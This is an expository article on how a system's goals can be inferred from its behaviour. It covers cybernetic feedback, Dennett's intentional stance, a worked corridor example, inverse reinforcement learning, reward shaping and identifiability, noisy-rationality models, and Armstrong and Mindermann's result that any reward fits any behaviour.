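# Inferring the Goals of a Physical System from Its Behaviour

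## The problem: from a physical description to a goal

Goal inference means using a physical system's behaviour or internal workings to determine which goal, if any, it pursues. The system may be a thermostat, a bacterium, a person, a committee or a computer program. People make such inferences constantly, usually without noticing. A formal method would take a physical description of the system and return a goal or indicate that the system has none. On one view, inferring goals is a more general problem than designing a machine with a chosen goal.

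A full physical description of an old-fashioned thermostat lists a metal strip that bends as it warms, a switch and a current. Anyone with these facts and the laws of physics can calculate when the boiler will come on without referring to a goal. The same holds for a bacterium swimming towards sugar, whose description lists receptors, proteins and rotating filaments, and presumably for a person, though nobody has written that description out. Yet people normally say that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, that the bacterium seeks food and that the person wants lunch. Such statements are useful because someone who knows only that the thermostat "wants" 20 degrees can predict what happens when a window blows open.

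### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made an early attempt to give purpose a place in natural science. They ignored an object's internal structure and considered only its input (any outside event that modifies it) and its output (any change it produces in its surroundings). They called behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy, which rules out a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a roulette wheel does not. Neither does a clock, because its hands do not move towards a final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

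The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the output. A machine that chases a moving light uses the light's direction and intensity to correct its course. If each correction overshoots by more than the last, the machine swings more and more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They also graded feedback by how far ahead it predicts. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be.

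This gave purpose a respectable mechanism, common to machines and animals, but it falls short as a method for finding goals. The definition depends heavily on the words "may be interpreted", and the paper admits that it is vague and "operationally largely meaningless". The paper defends the concept by appealing to voluntary action, where it takes the purpose to be a physiological fact, but that defence does not extend to a torpedo. It also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it keeps a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. Finally, it offers no rule for identifying the target from a record of behaviour when nobody knows the target beforehand.

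### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) shifted the question from mechanism to prediction. He asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves and described three strategies, which he called stances. An opponent who takes the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state. One who takes the design stance assumes that each part will do its job and traces the steps of the program. One who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out the best move, given the goals and rules of chess. Only the intentional stance is practical against a good program.

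One can move between stances. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. A glance at the dial is enough to predict when it will ring, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics. The essay also explains how to use the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat the object as rational, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, works out which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will further those desires in light of those beliefs.

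The recipe seems to work even on objects we wouldn't normally credit with goals. Dennett observed that a lectern could be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replied that it gives the observer no new predictive power, because the observer already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

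That reply raises another worry, which Dennett credited to Robert Nozick. Martians who could track every particle in a human body would gain no predictive power from beliefs and desires either, so people would be agents only to observers of limited ability. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal vibrations, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks out what those movements have in common. He held that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* has a similar but stricter condition, that a goal should unify behaviour that no single physical explanation covers. An animal meets this condition because it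 seeks food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour. A thermostat does badly by this standard, since one switch accounts for everything it does.

Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to other input and output devices, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we can't tell from a complete description of the mechanism alone whether its goal concerns heat, water or speed. The more ways a device has of sensing and warming the room, the fewer other jobs it would fit, and the harder its goal would be to reinterpret.

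### What any method must supply

Dennett's recipe is informal. Turning it into a procedure requires a boundary for the system, a set of candidate goals, a model of how a goal produces behaviour, and a rule for choosing among the goals that fit the observed behaviour.

The boundary between a system and its environment determines what counts as input and what counts as output. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) defines an agent as an entity that is distinguished within a strictly larger system and exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness, so someone has to choose which part of the system to distinguish. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong with the person or with the surroundings depending on how the person is using it. Most theories of rational choice avoid the problem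 by assuming fixed input and output channels, like the screen and controller of a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this assumption fails for an agent in the physical world, because the agent is made of the same sort of parts as its environment and there are no well-defined channels between the two.

Any candidate goal must be described at some level of detail. If a mouse in a maze runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be to get that piece, to get any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how, in general, to distinguish a goal described by *n* propositions from one described by the same propositions plus another. They think this is very hard without precise definitions of the goals, and doubt that such definitions are practical beyond toy examples.

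A goal predicts behaviour only in combination with other assumptions. When Dennett's mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, everyone can predict which way it will go, based on its supposed beliefs and competence as well as its desires. If we assumed different beliefs, or that the mouse reliably does the opposite of what would serve it, we would infer a different desire from the same run. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the assumed link from goal to behaviour the planner. It includes both the agent's rationality and its mistakes, and they define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

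A rule for choosing is necessary because every behaviour provably fits some goal. A rock's behaviour fits the goal of rolling downhill or, in an example from Abel and colleagues, of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They conclude that a system's agency can only be judged relative to a set of prior commitments, which they call a reference frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes how a system changes over time, which is physical and testable, from its goal, which the observer imposes and another observer might impose differently. Calling the choice of frame arbitrary goes further than the argument supports, because two observers who start from different frames can still compare how well each frame predicts. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for selecting a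 frame.

### A token in a corridor

A small example illustrates all this. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. A token starts in cell 2. At every step it pushes left or right, and a push against a wall leaves it where it is. An observer watches six steps. The token moves to cell 3, then 4, then 5, and stays there for the remaining three steps.

The corridor is an example of a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. Armstrong and Mindermann write its goal-free part as a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a starting state. In the corridor, the states are the five cells, the actions are the two pushes, moves always succeed, and the starting state is cell 2. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function, which assigns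 a number to each state and action, completes the process. It might assign 1 to every step spent in cell 5 and 0 to any other. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the system receives only a signal related to the state. For example, a token that could sense walls but not read cell numbers could not tell cells 2, 3 and 4 apart.

A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of inputs. "Push right in every cell" is one example. This policy covers more than the six observed steps, since it also specifies what the token would do in cell 1, which the token never entered. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) imagines an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs.

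A utility function gives each outcome or whole history a number, with higher numbers for what the system wants more. For example, it might give 10 to a history that ends in cell 5 and 0 to any other. A reward function is a utility function that assigns its numbers step by step. Oesterheld (2015) notes in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* that doubling every number leaves a single system's preferences unchanged. A goal is therefore identifiable if the evidence fixes it up to harmless differences like this one. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a last push from cell 4 reached cell 5 nine times in ten, its expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. When rewards arrive over many steps, a discount factor below 1 usually makes later ones count for less. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward three steps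 away is multiplied by about 0.73.

Bayes' rule turns a model of how goals produce behaviour into a judgement about goals:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

The prior, P(goal), is the probability of the goal before the behaviour is observed. If two goals have equal priors and the observed run is four times as likely under the first as under the second, the first becomes four times as probable as the second. Priors are often based on description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. A program that prints "right" a thousand times can be very short, whereas a record of a thousand coin tosses generally needs about a thousand bits. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018)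 use this weighting for their universal prior in *Agents and Devices*. The lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that lengths in two languages can differ by an arbitrarily large constant.

At least four interpretations fit what the token did. The table gives the probability of the six observed pushes under each one, assuming the token chooses at random, with equal probability, whenever both pushes are equally good under that interpretation.

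| Reading | Reward function | How the token chooses | Probability of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants cell 5 | 1 per step in cell 5 | picks the best push | 1 |
| It avoids cell 1 | −1 per step in cell 1 | picks the best push | 1/32 |
| It wants cell 1 and always errs | 1 per step in cell 1 | picks the worst push | 1/32 |
| It is a device that pushes right | none | pushes right in every cell | 1 |

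A token that only avoids cell 1 has a reason to push right in cell 2 and nowhere else on its path. Each of its other five pushes is equally likely to go left or right, which gives the figure of 1/32. If the token were equally likely beforehand to want cell 5 or to avoid cell 1, and these were the only two possibilities, Bayes' rule would give a probability of 32/33, or about 97 per cent, that it wants cell 5.

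Observing the token for longer can't show whether it is avoiding cell 1 or trying to reach cell 1 and always choosing the worst push. The worst push under one reward function is the best push under its negative, so both explanations predict the same runs from every starting cell. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the token's competence.

A token whose goal is cell 5 and a device that pushes right also behave identically in this corridor, wherever they start. A simplicity prior may favour one of them, but the difference in description length is small, and a change of programming language could reverse it. Adding a sixth cell on the right would be more informative, because the device would continue to the new wall and a token whose goal is cell 5 would turn back. However, a token whose goal is the last cell, whatever its number, would also continue to the new wall.

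## Why every behaviour fits some goal

The token in the corridor had four readings, but many more are possible. Every deterministic policy, however erratic, is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to each action the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 to any other action.

Suppose the token pushes right on odd-numbered steps and left on even-numbered ones, so that it moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The recipe gives a reward of 1 for each push that matches this pattern. Over six steps the token gets a total reward of 6, and no other sequence of pushes gets more. For a token that always pushes right, the recipe gives a reward of 1 for every right push. If an action can prolong the run, the rewards must stop permanently after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise a system might depart once to make the run longer and get more reward.

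A still simpler utility function gives every history the same number. If every sequence of six pushes scores 7, all 64 sequences are optimal, including the one the observer saw. A token that tosses a coin before each push is also optimal under this function. Always pushing right scores just as well, though, so the coin-tossing policy is never the only optimal one.

Bayes' rule treats these two utility functions differently. An indifferent token that pushes at random would produce the observed run with probability 1/64, so the run is strong evidence against constant utility compared with a goal of reaching cell 5. The made-to-measure utility function gives the run the maximum probability of 1. An observer can construct such a function for any run, so only the prior can count against it.

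### What coherence theorems leave open

These constructions are relevant to the argument that rational agents maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with C, it would pay a small fee to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and would end up with C again, minus the fees. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms, which rule out such cycles, the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Such results are called coherence theorems. Some writers on AI have inferred from them that sufficiently capable systems will pursue goals.

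The AI researcher Rohin Shah rejected that inference. As Ronny Fernandez summarises it in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah's argument is that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Shah's example was a robot that just twitches. It makes no effort to go on twitching, yet it perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its twitches and 0 to anything else. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes the same point about any history of behaviour, since an agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Even the cycle of swaps is not irrational if the outcomes are whole histories, because an agent may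 rank a history with three paid swaps above one with none.

The claim that a system maximises a utility function therefore excludes no behaviour unless we limit which utility functions are allowed. For example, suppose that the token's run never ends and that its reward depends only on its current cell, with a fixed discount factor. No such reward makes it strictly best to push right on the first visit to cell 3 and left on the second, because the same future rewards are available on both visits.

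Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. He calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. The robot fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts it as well as one that models the whole world and searches for the best action, and is much shorter. In his looser version, a system seems goal-directed to someone if treating it that way is their best way of predicting it. One commenter objected that many people's best model of a laptop is that it pursues goals, which applies more to the looser version than to the one about program length. Another pointed out that applying the test requires working out what the system will do, and that knowing whether it has goals may then add little. This is more of a problem for someone who wants to predict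 behaviour than for someone who already has the behaviour and wants to know the goal.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's conclusion goes too far, because coherence still pushes systems towards goals. Even if she is right about what systems tend to become, an observer still needs a way to tell whether a particular system has a goal yet, and which one.

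### Inverse reinforcement learning

The ambiguity persists even if the observer assumes that the system is an agent following the best policy for some reward function in a fully known environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and finds a policy. They meant the inverse problem to be useful for learning skilled behaviour from an expert and for finding out what reward function a natural system optimises. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

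Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the policy's action in every state must lead to a next state whose value is, on average, at least as high as under any other action. A state's value is the total discounted reward that the policy collects from that state onwards. Songhwai Oh derives the optimality condition in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

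With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step in cell 5, pushing right collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from cell 5, and 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561 from cells 4, 3, 2 and 1. The values rise to the right, so pushing right is optimal. It remains optimal in every cell if each step in cell 1 also earns a reward of 0.7. A token that starts in cell 1 would collect 7 in total by staying there, but about 7.26 if it moves to cell 5. The token's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether cell 1 has this reward.

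### Reward shaping

Reward shaping produces such ambiguities systematically. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, add this term to its reward, where γ is the discount factor:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

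The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next, and discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the system starts. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with showing in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

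If the potential of each cell in the corridor equals its value under the original reward of 1 per step in cell 5, then a left push from cell 4 to cell 3 has a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

| Cell | Potential | Original reward, either push | Shaped reward, right push | Shaped reward, left push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.561 | 0 | 0 | −0.656 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | −1.385 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.539 |
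| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |

Under the original reward, the token's goal is to be in cell 5. Under the shaped reward, it gets no reward for its location and is penalised for pushing left. From cell 2, always pushing right yields 7.29 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one, while always pushing left yields 0 and −7.29. Always pushing right is therefore better by 7.29 under both rewards.

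As before, adding a sixth cell separates the two goals, provided that pushing either way from that cell earns no reward and the rewards in the table stay the same. A token whose goal is to be in cell 5 keeps returning to it, while one whose goal is to avoid pushing left moves on to cell 6 and gains nothing by returning. The 1999 result still holds if you recalculate the added term for the longer corridor, but the rewards in the table were calculated for a corridor that ended at cell 5.

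Economists face the same difficulty when they predict the effects of a new policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the tax, so there is little data on what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. A reward function that only reproduced behaviour under the existing tax could have given wrong predictions for other rates.

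### What a known noise model fixes

An agent that sometimes varies its actions reveals more than one that always picks the best. Cao and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a known number λ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The optimal policy is then

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ]

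Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the value of state s, bonuses included. If λ is 1 and the token pushes right nine times in ten in a given cell, then pushing right is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than pushing left in that cell. If the token always pushed right, we could infer only that pushing right was at least as good as pushing left.

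In the economists' version, the randomness comes from shocks that the observer cannot see, not from a taste for variety. The agent always takes its best action, but the shocks keep changing which action is best. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with shocks of a suitable form and scale, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two models. Both models assume the form of the noise is known, and an agent is harder to interpret when the form of its mistakes is unknown.

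Even an observer who knows the policy, the environment, the discount factor and λ exactly cannot recover the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

The terms in v form a shaping term with potential −v, so in a fixed environment the noise model removes every ambiguity except shaping. For example, the hidden liking for cell 1 would now change the probabilities of the token's pushes.

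The corridor has ten unknown rewards, one for each push in each cell. The policy supplies only five independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two pushes in a cell must add up to 1. That leaves five free numbers, one per cell. Setting every v to zero treats the token as an agent that attaches no value to the future and prefers right pushes to left ones. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

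Economists often supply the missing information by fixing beforehand the reward in every state for one action, which Kang calls an anchor action. In the corridor, this would give the observer exactly the five missing numbers, but only by assuming part of the goal.

### Several environments or discount factors

A shaping term depends on the discount factor and on where each action leads, so a term that leaves behaviour unchanged in one setting will usually change it in another. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine a reward up to an added constant by watching two agents that share it but have different discount factors or environments, provided the settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in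 the second produce the same shaped reward, because the observer then cannot tell that reward from the original.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test on the rank of a matrix and proves that the test is necessary and sufficient. For one environment and two discount factors, the test involves assigning each state a number so that, in every state, all the actions lead to the same number on average. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the only way to do this is to give every state the same number.

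The corridor passes this test. The two pushes lead from cell 1 to cells 1 and 2, so those cells need the same number. From cell 2 they lead to cells 1 and 3, so cell 3 needs that number too, and the same reasoning extends to all five cells. An observer could therefore tell a desire for cell 5 from a dislike of pushing left by watching a patient token and an impatient one, if both had the same reward and the noise model were known.

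A ring of six cells with no walls fails the test, because every push moves the token between an odd-numbered cell and an even-numbered one. An agent's preference for even-numbered cells cannot affect its choices there, so watching the agent will never reveal that preference, whatever the discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove a similar result for any part of the state, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. In that case, the reward cannot be identified however many agents are observed.

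The positive results need near-perfect data. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated environment can change the outcome of the rank test. The results also require the reward to stay the same across settings, which is a substantial assumption about a person or an animal. However, under a further condition that Rolland and colleagues give, observing two agents in two environments is enough to find the best policy for a third environment, even though the reward remains unknown.

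### When only a set of rewards is known

Recent work starts from the set of rewards that fit the evidence, known as the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a constraint. A demonstration might establish that a policy is within some margin of optimal, and a comparison might establish that one run is worth at least as much as another. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that meets the constraints and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error across the feasible set. The size of that error shows how far the evidence is from settling the question.

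In their example, an imaginary person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. These objects lie on a three-lane road, and the method estimates how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of simulated evidence left possible answers from −0.62 to 1.02, and the method returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have given an error of about 1.64. The guarantee is sound but weak, because the range includes zero and the evidence therefore doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers.

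*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that the feasible set, meaning the rewards consistent with the demonstrations, shrinks as more imperfect demonstrators contribute, and gives guarantees for recovering the reward. However, demonstrations alone can never rule out a constant reward if each constraint only requires a policy to be optimal or nearly optimal, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can estimate the feasible set efficiently in environments with very many states, even if they have a convenient linear structure.

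An observer who wants a more definite answer can restrict the candidate goals, for example to rewards built from a few chosen features. Rolland and colleagues show that this makes identification easier. The observer can also penalise complexity, which lowers the prior probability of a utility function that only restates a complicated policy. Varying the circumstances, as the sixth cell does, separates goals that lead to the same actions in one setting but not in another. If that fails, looking inside the system may help, because two systems with the same policy can work in different ways.

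## Separating what a system wants from the mistakes it makes

An observer who assumes that a system always takes the best action must rule out a candidate goal after a single mistake. If the token pushes left once on its way to cell 5, the run has zero probability under the goal of being in cell 5. Most methods therefore assume that systems usually, but not always, choose well. But the observer then has to decide which actions were mistakes, and two observers who decide differently can infer different goals from the same behaviour.

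### The noisy-choice model

The usual model of imperfect choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp[βQ(s, a)] / Σ exp[βQ(s, b)]

This is the noise model of Cao and colleagues with β in place of 1/λ, except that Q(s, a) excludes bonuses for randomness. The sum runs over every available action b. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best action.

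Suppose the token's goal is either cell 5 or cell 1, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that the token gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in its goal cell. Let β be 1 and the discount factor 0.9. If the goal is cell 5, a right push from cell 2 has a value of 7.29 and a left push has a value of 5.90, so the token pushes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.39), or 0.80. If the goal is cell 1, it pushes right from cell 2 with probability 0.15. For each goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the pushes seen in the run, then applies Bayes' rule.

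| Pushes observed | Probability if it wants cell 5 | Probability if it wants cell 1 | Posterior for cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First push | 0.80 | 0.15 | 84% |
| First three | 0.56 | 0.005 | 99.0% |
| All six | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 99.9% |

A mistake no longer rules out a goal. If the token had pushed right, left, right, right and right, the posterior probability of cell 5 would still be about 99 per cent.

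The answer depends on β. With β at 0.1, the original six pushes would raise the probability of cell 5 only to 67 per cent, because a token this unreliable often pushes the wrong way. An observer who doesn't fix the size of the reward in advance can tolerate a wrong β, since choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong β then only rescales the inferred reward. The paper's method does not cover systems that never err.

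### How people infer goals

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. Participants watched a dot move around a 17-by-9 grid containing three goals, labelled A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens moving towards goals.

In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that paused partway, and rated how likely each goal was at that point. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete paths to a single visible goal and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

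Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with four models, all of which used noisy choice and penalised the alien for the distance it travelled. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a stop at a subgoal. The fourth was a simple heuristic based only on the alien's most recent movement. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

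| Model | Judging mid-path | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because their predictions match on most paths. They differ when the wall has a gap. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. When an alien went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest movement fitted both equally well. The heuristic's ratings for A and B were about equal there.

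In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model best matched people's judgements with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. The fixed-goal model needed the lower value, which assumes noisier behaviour, because it could not represent a change of goal and so had to treat detours as noise. How much error an observer sees in a system therefore depends on which goals the observer considers.

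These correlations measure agreement with people, not with anyone's actual goals, and the participants already knew they were watching agents. Mazes also suit the assumption of near-rational choice. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to navigate two-dimensional spaces, and to interpret others doing so, almost optimally.

### Mistakes that repeat

Random slips tend to average out over a long record, but people often make the same mistake again and again. Suppose the token wants cell 5 but has a fault that makes it push left whenever it is in cell 4. Starting from cell 2, it moves to cell 3 and then goes back and forth between cells 3 and 4 for ever. An observer who uses the noise model above, with β at 1 and the same two candidate goals, will find each round trip about 12 per cent more likely if the token wants cell 1. After 40 round trips, the observer will be about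 95 per cent sure that the token wants cell 1, the cell farthest from its real goal, and further observation will make the observer more certain.

Armstrong and Mindermann credit *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015), among other work, with showing that noisy rationality can fail because people depart from rationality systematically. The paper instead models particular biases and infers them together with the agent's preferences. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to the immediate present. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but takes the single chocolate when the thirtieth day arrives.

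Shah also described why the noise model goes wrong. The model treats mistakes as random, so under the true goal, a person who makes the same mistake every time they meet a situation is like a coin that lands tails every time. Since that is very improbable, the observer concludes that the person wanted the bad outcome. The calculation may not reveal this error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when behaviour does not come from the assumed model of choice, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

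Some choices look like mistakes only because the observer has less information than the decision-maker had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that medical records may omit things the doctor could see, which can make a nearly optimal treatment look like a poor one. They developed an algorithm that estimates how much information might be missing, and tried it on simulations and intensive care records.

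An agent's bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer the agent's rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from its choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who already knows the agent is an optimist can tell which reward is larger.

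### Christiano's "easy" problem

More data and faster computers may not be enough to separate what a system wants from the mistakes it makes. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano devised a thought experiment, which he called the easy goal inference problem, in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a table that lists what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered the general problem wide open, and thought it would remain very hard even if the person made fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

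The table shows everything the person will do, including how they will reply to every question about their own goals. Those replies are further behaviour to interpret, because people may misjudge or misreport what they want.

Christiano was interested in machines that make better decisions than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of a person would only let a machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" because it specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard and therefore which to keep.

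Ordinary machine learning can't supply that model, because it selects models by how well they predict, which doesn't show which parts of a decision were good. Christiano doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also thought it risky to look for a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they ask about a person's goals. Cognitive science might eventually show that the question was never well defined.

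He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He did not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of this difficulty. They write a policy π as the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R:

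p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and the environment completely, and looks for the planner p and reward function R that produced π. Any pair with p(R) = π is compatible with the behaviour. The theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The theorem also states that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to that policy.

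An observer cannot rule out any reward function, however much behaviour they see, unless they assume something about the planner. Watching agents in several environments can reduce the ambiguity left by reward shaping, but it does not help here because a planner can specify the system's response to every environment.

Acting on a wrong guess can be costly. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the difference between the highest total reward that any policy could collect and the total V(π) that π collects. Reversing the sign of R turns its worst policy into the best one, so the regret of π under R and its regret under −R always add up to the same amount:

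[max V − V(π)] + [V(π) − min V] = max V − min V

One or both of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of max V − min V. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. An observer who acts on the system's behalf without being able to rule out any reward function can't guarantee a regret below half the worst possible regret.

For a token that pushes right in every cell, the compatible pairs include three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The table also lists a more natural pair and its negative.

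| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What would be best for the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | returns "push right" for any reward function | nothing matters |
| Greedy | 1 for a right push, 0 for a left push | picks the push with the highest immediate reward | pushing right |
| Anti-rational | −1 for a right push, 0 for a left push | picks the push with the lowest immediate reward | pushing left |
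| Natural | 1 per step in cell 5 | picks the push with the highest long-run reward | being in cell 5 |
| Natural, negated | −1 per step in cell 5 | picks the push with the lowest long-run reward | being anywhere else |

All five produce exactly the same pushes.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Results of this kind, known as No Free Lunch theorems, can usually be avoided by giving simple explanations a higher prior probability. The paper's main result is that this remedy fails here, even though a planner that does the exact opposite of what the system wants looks contrived and a simplicity prior might be expected to penalise it.

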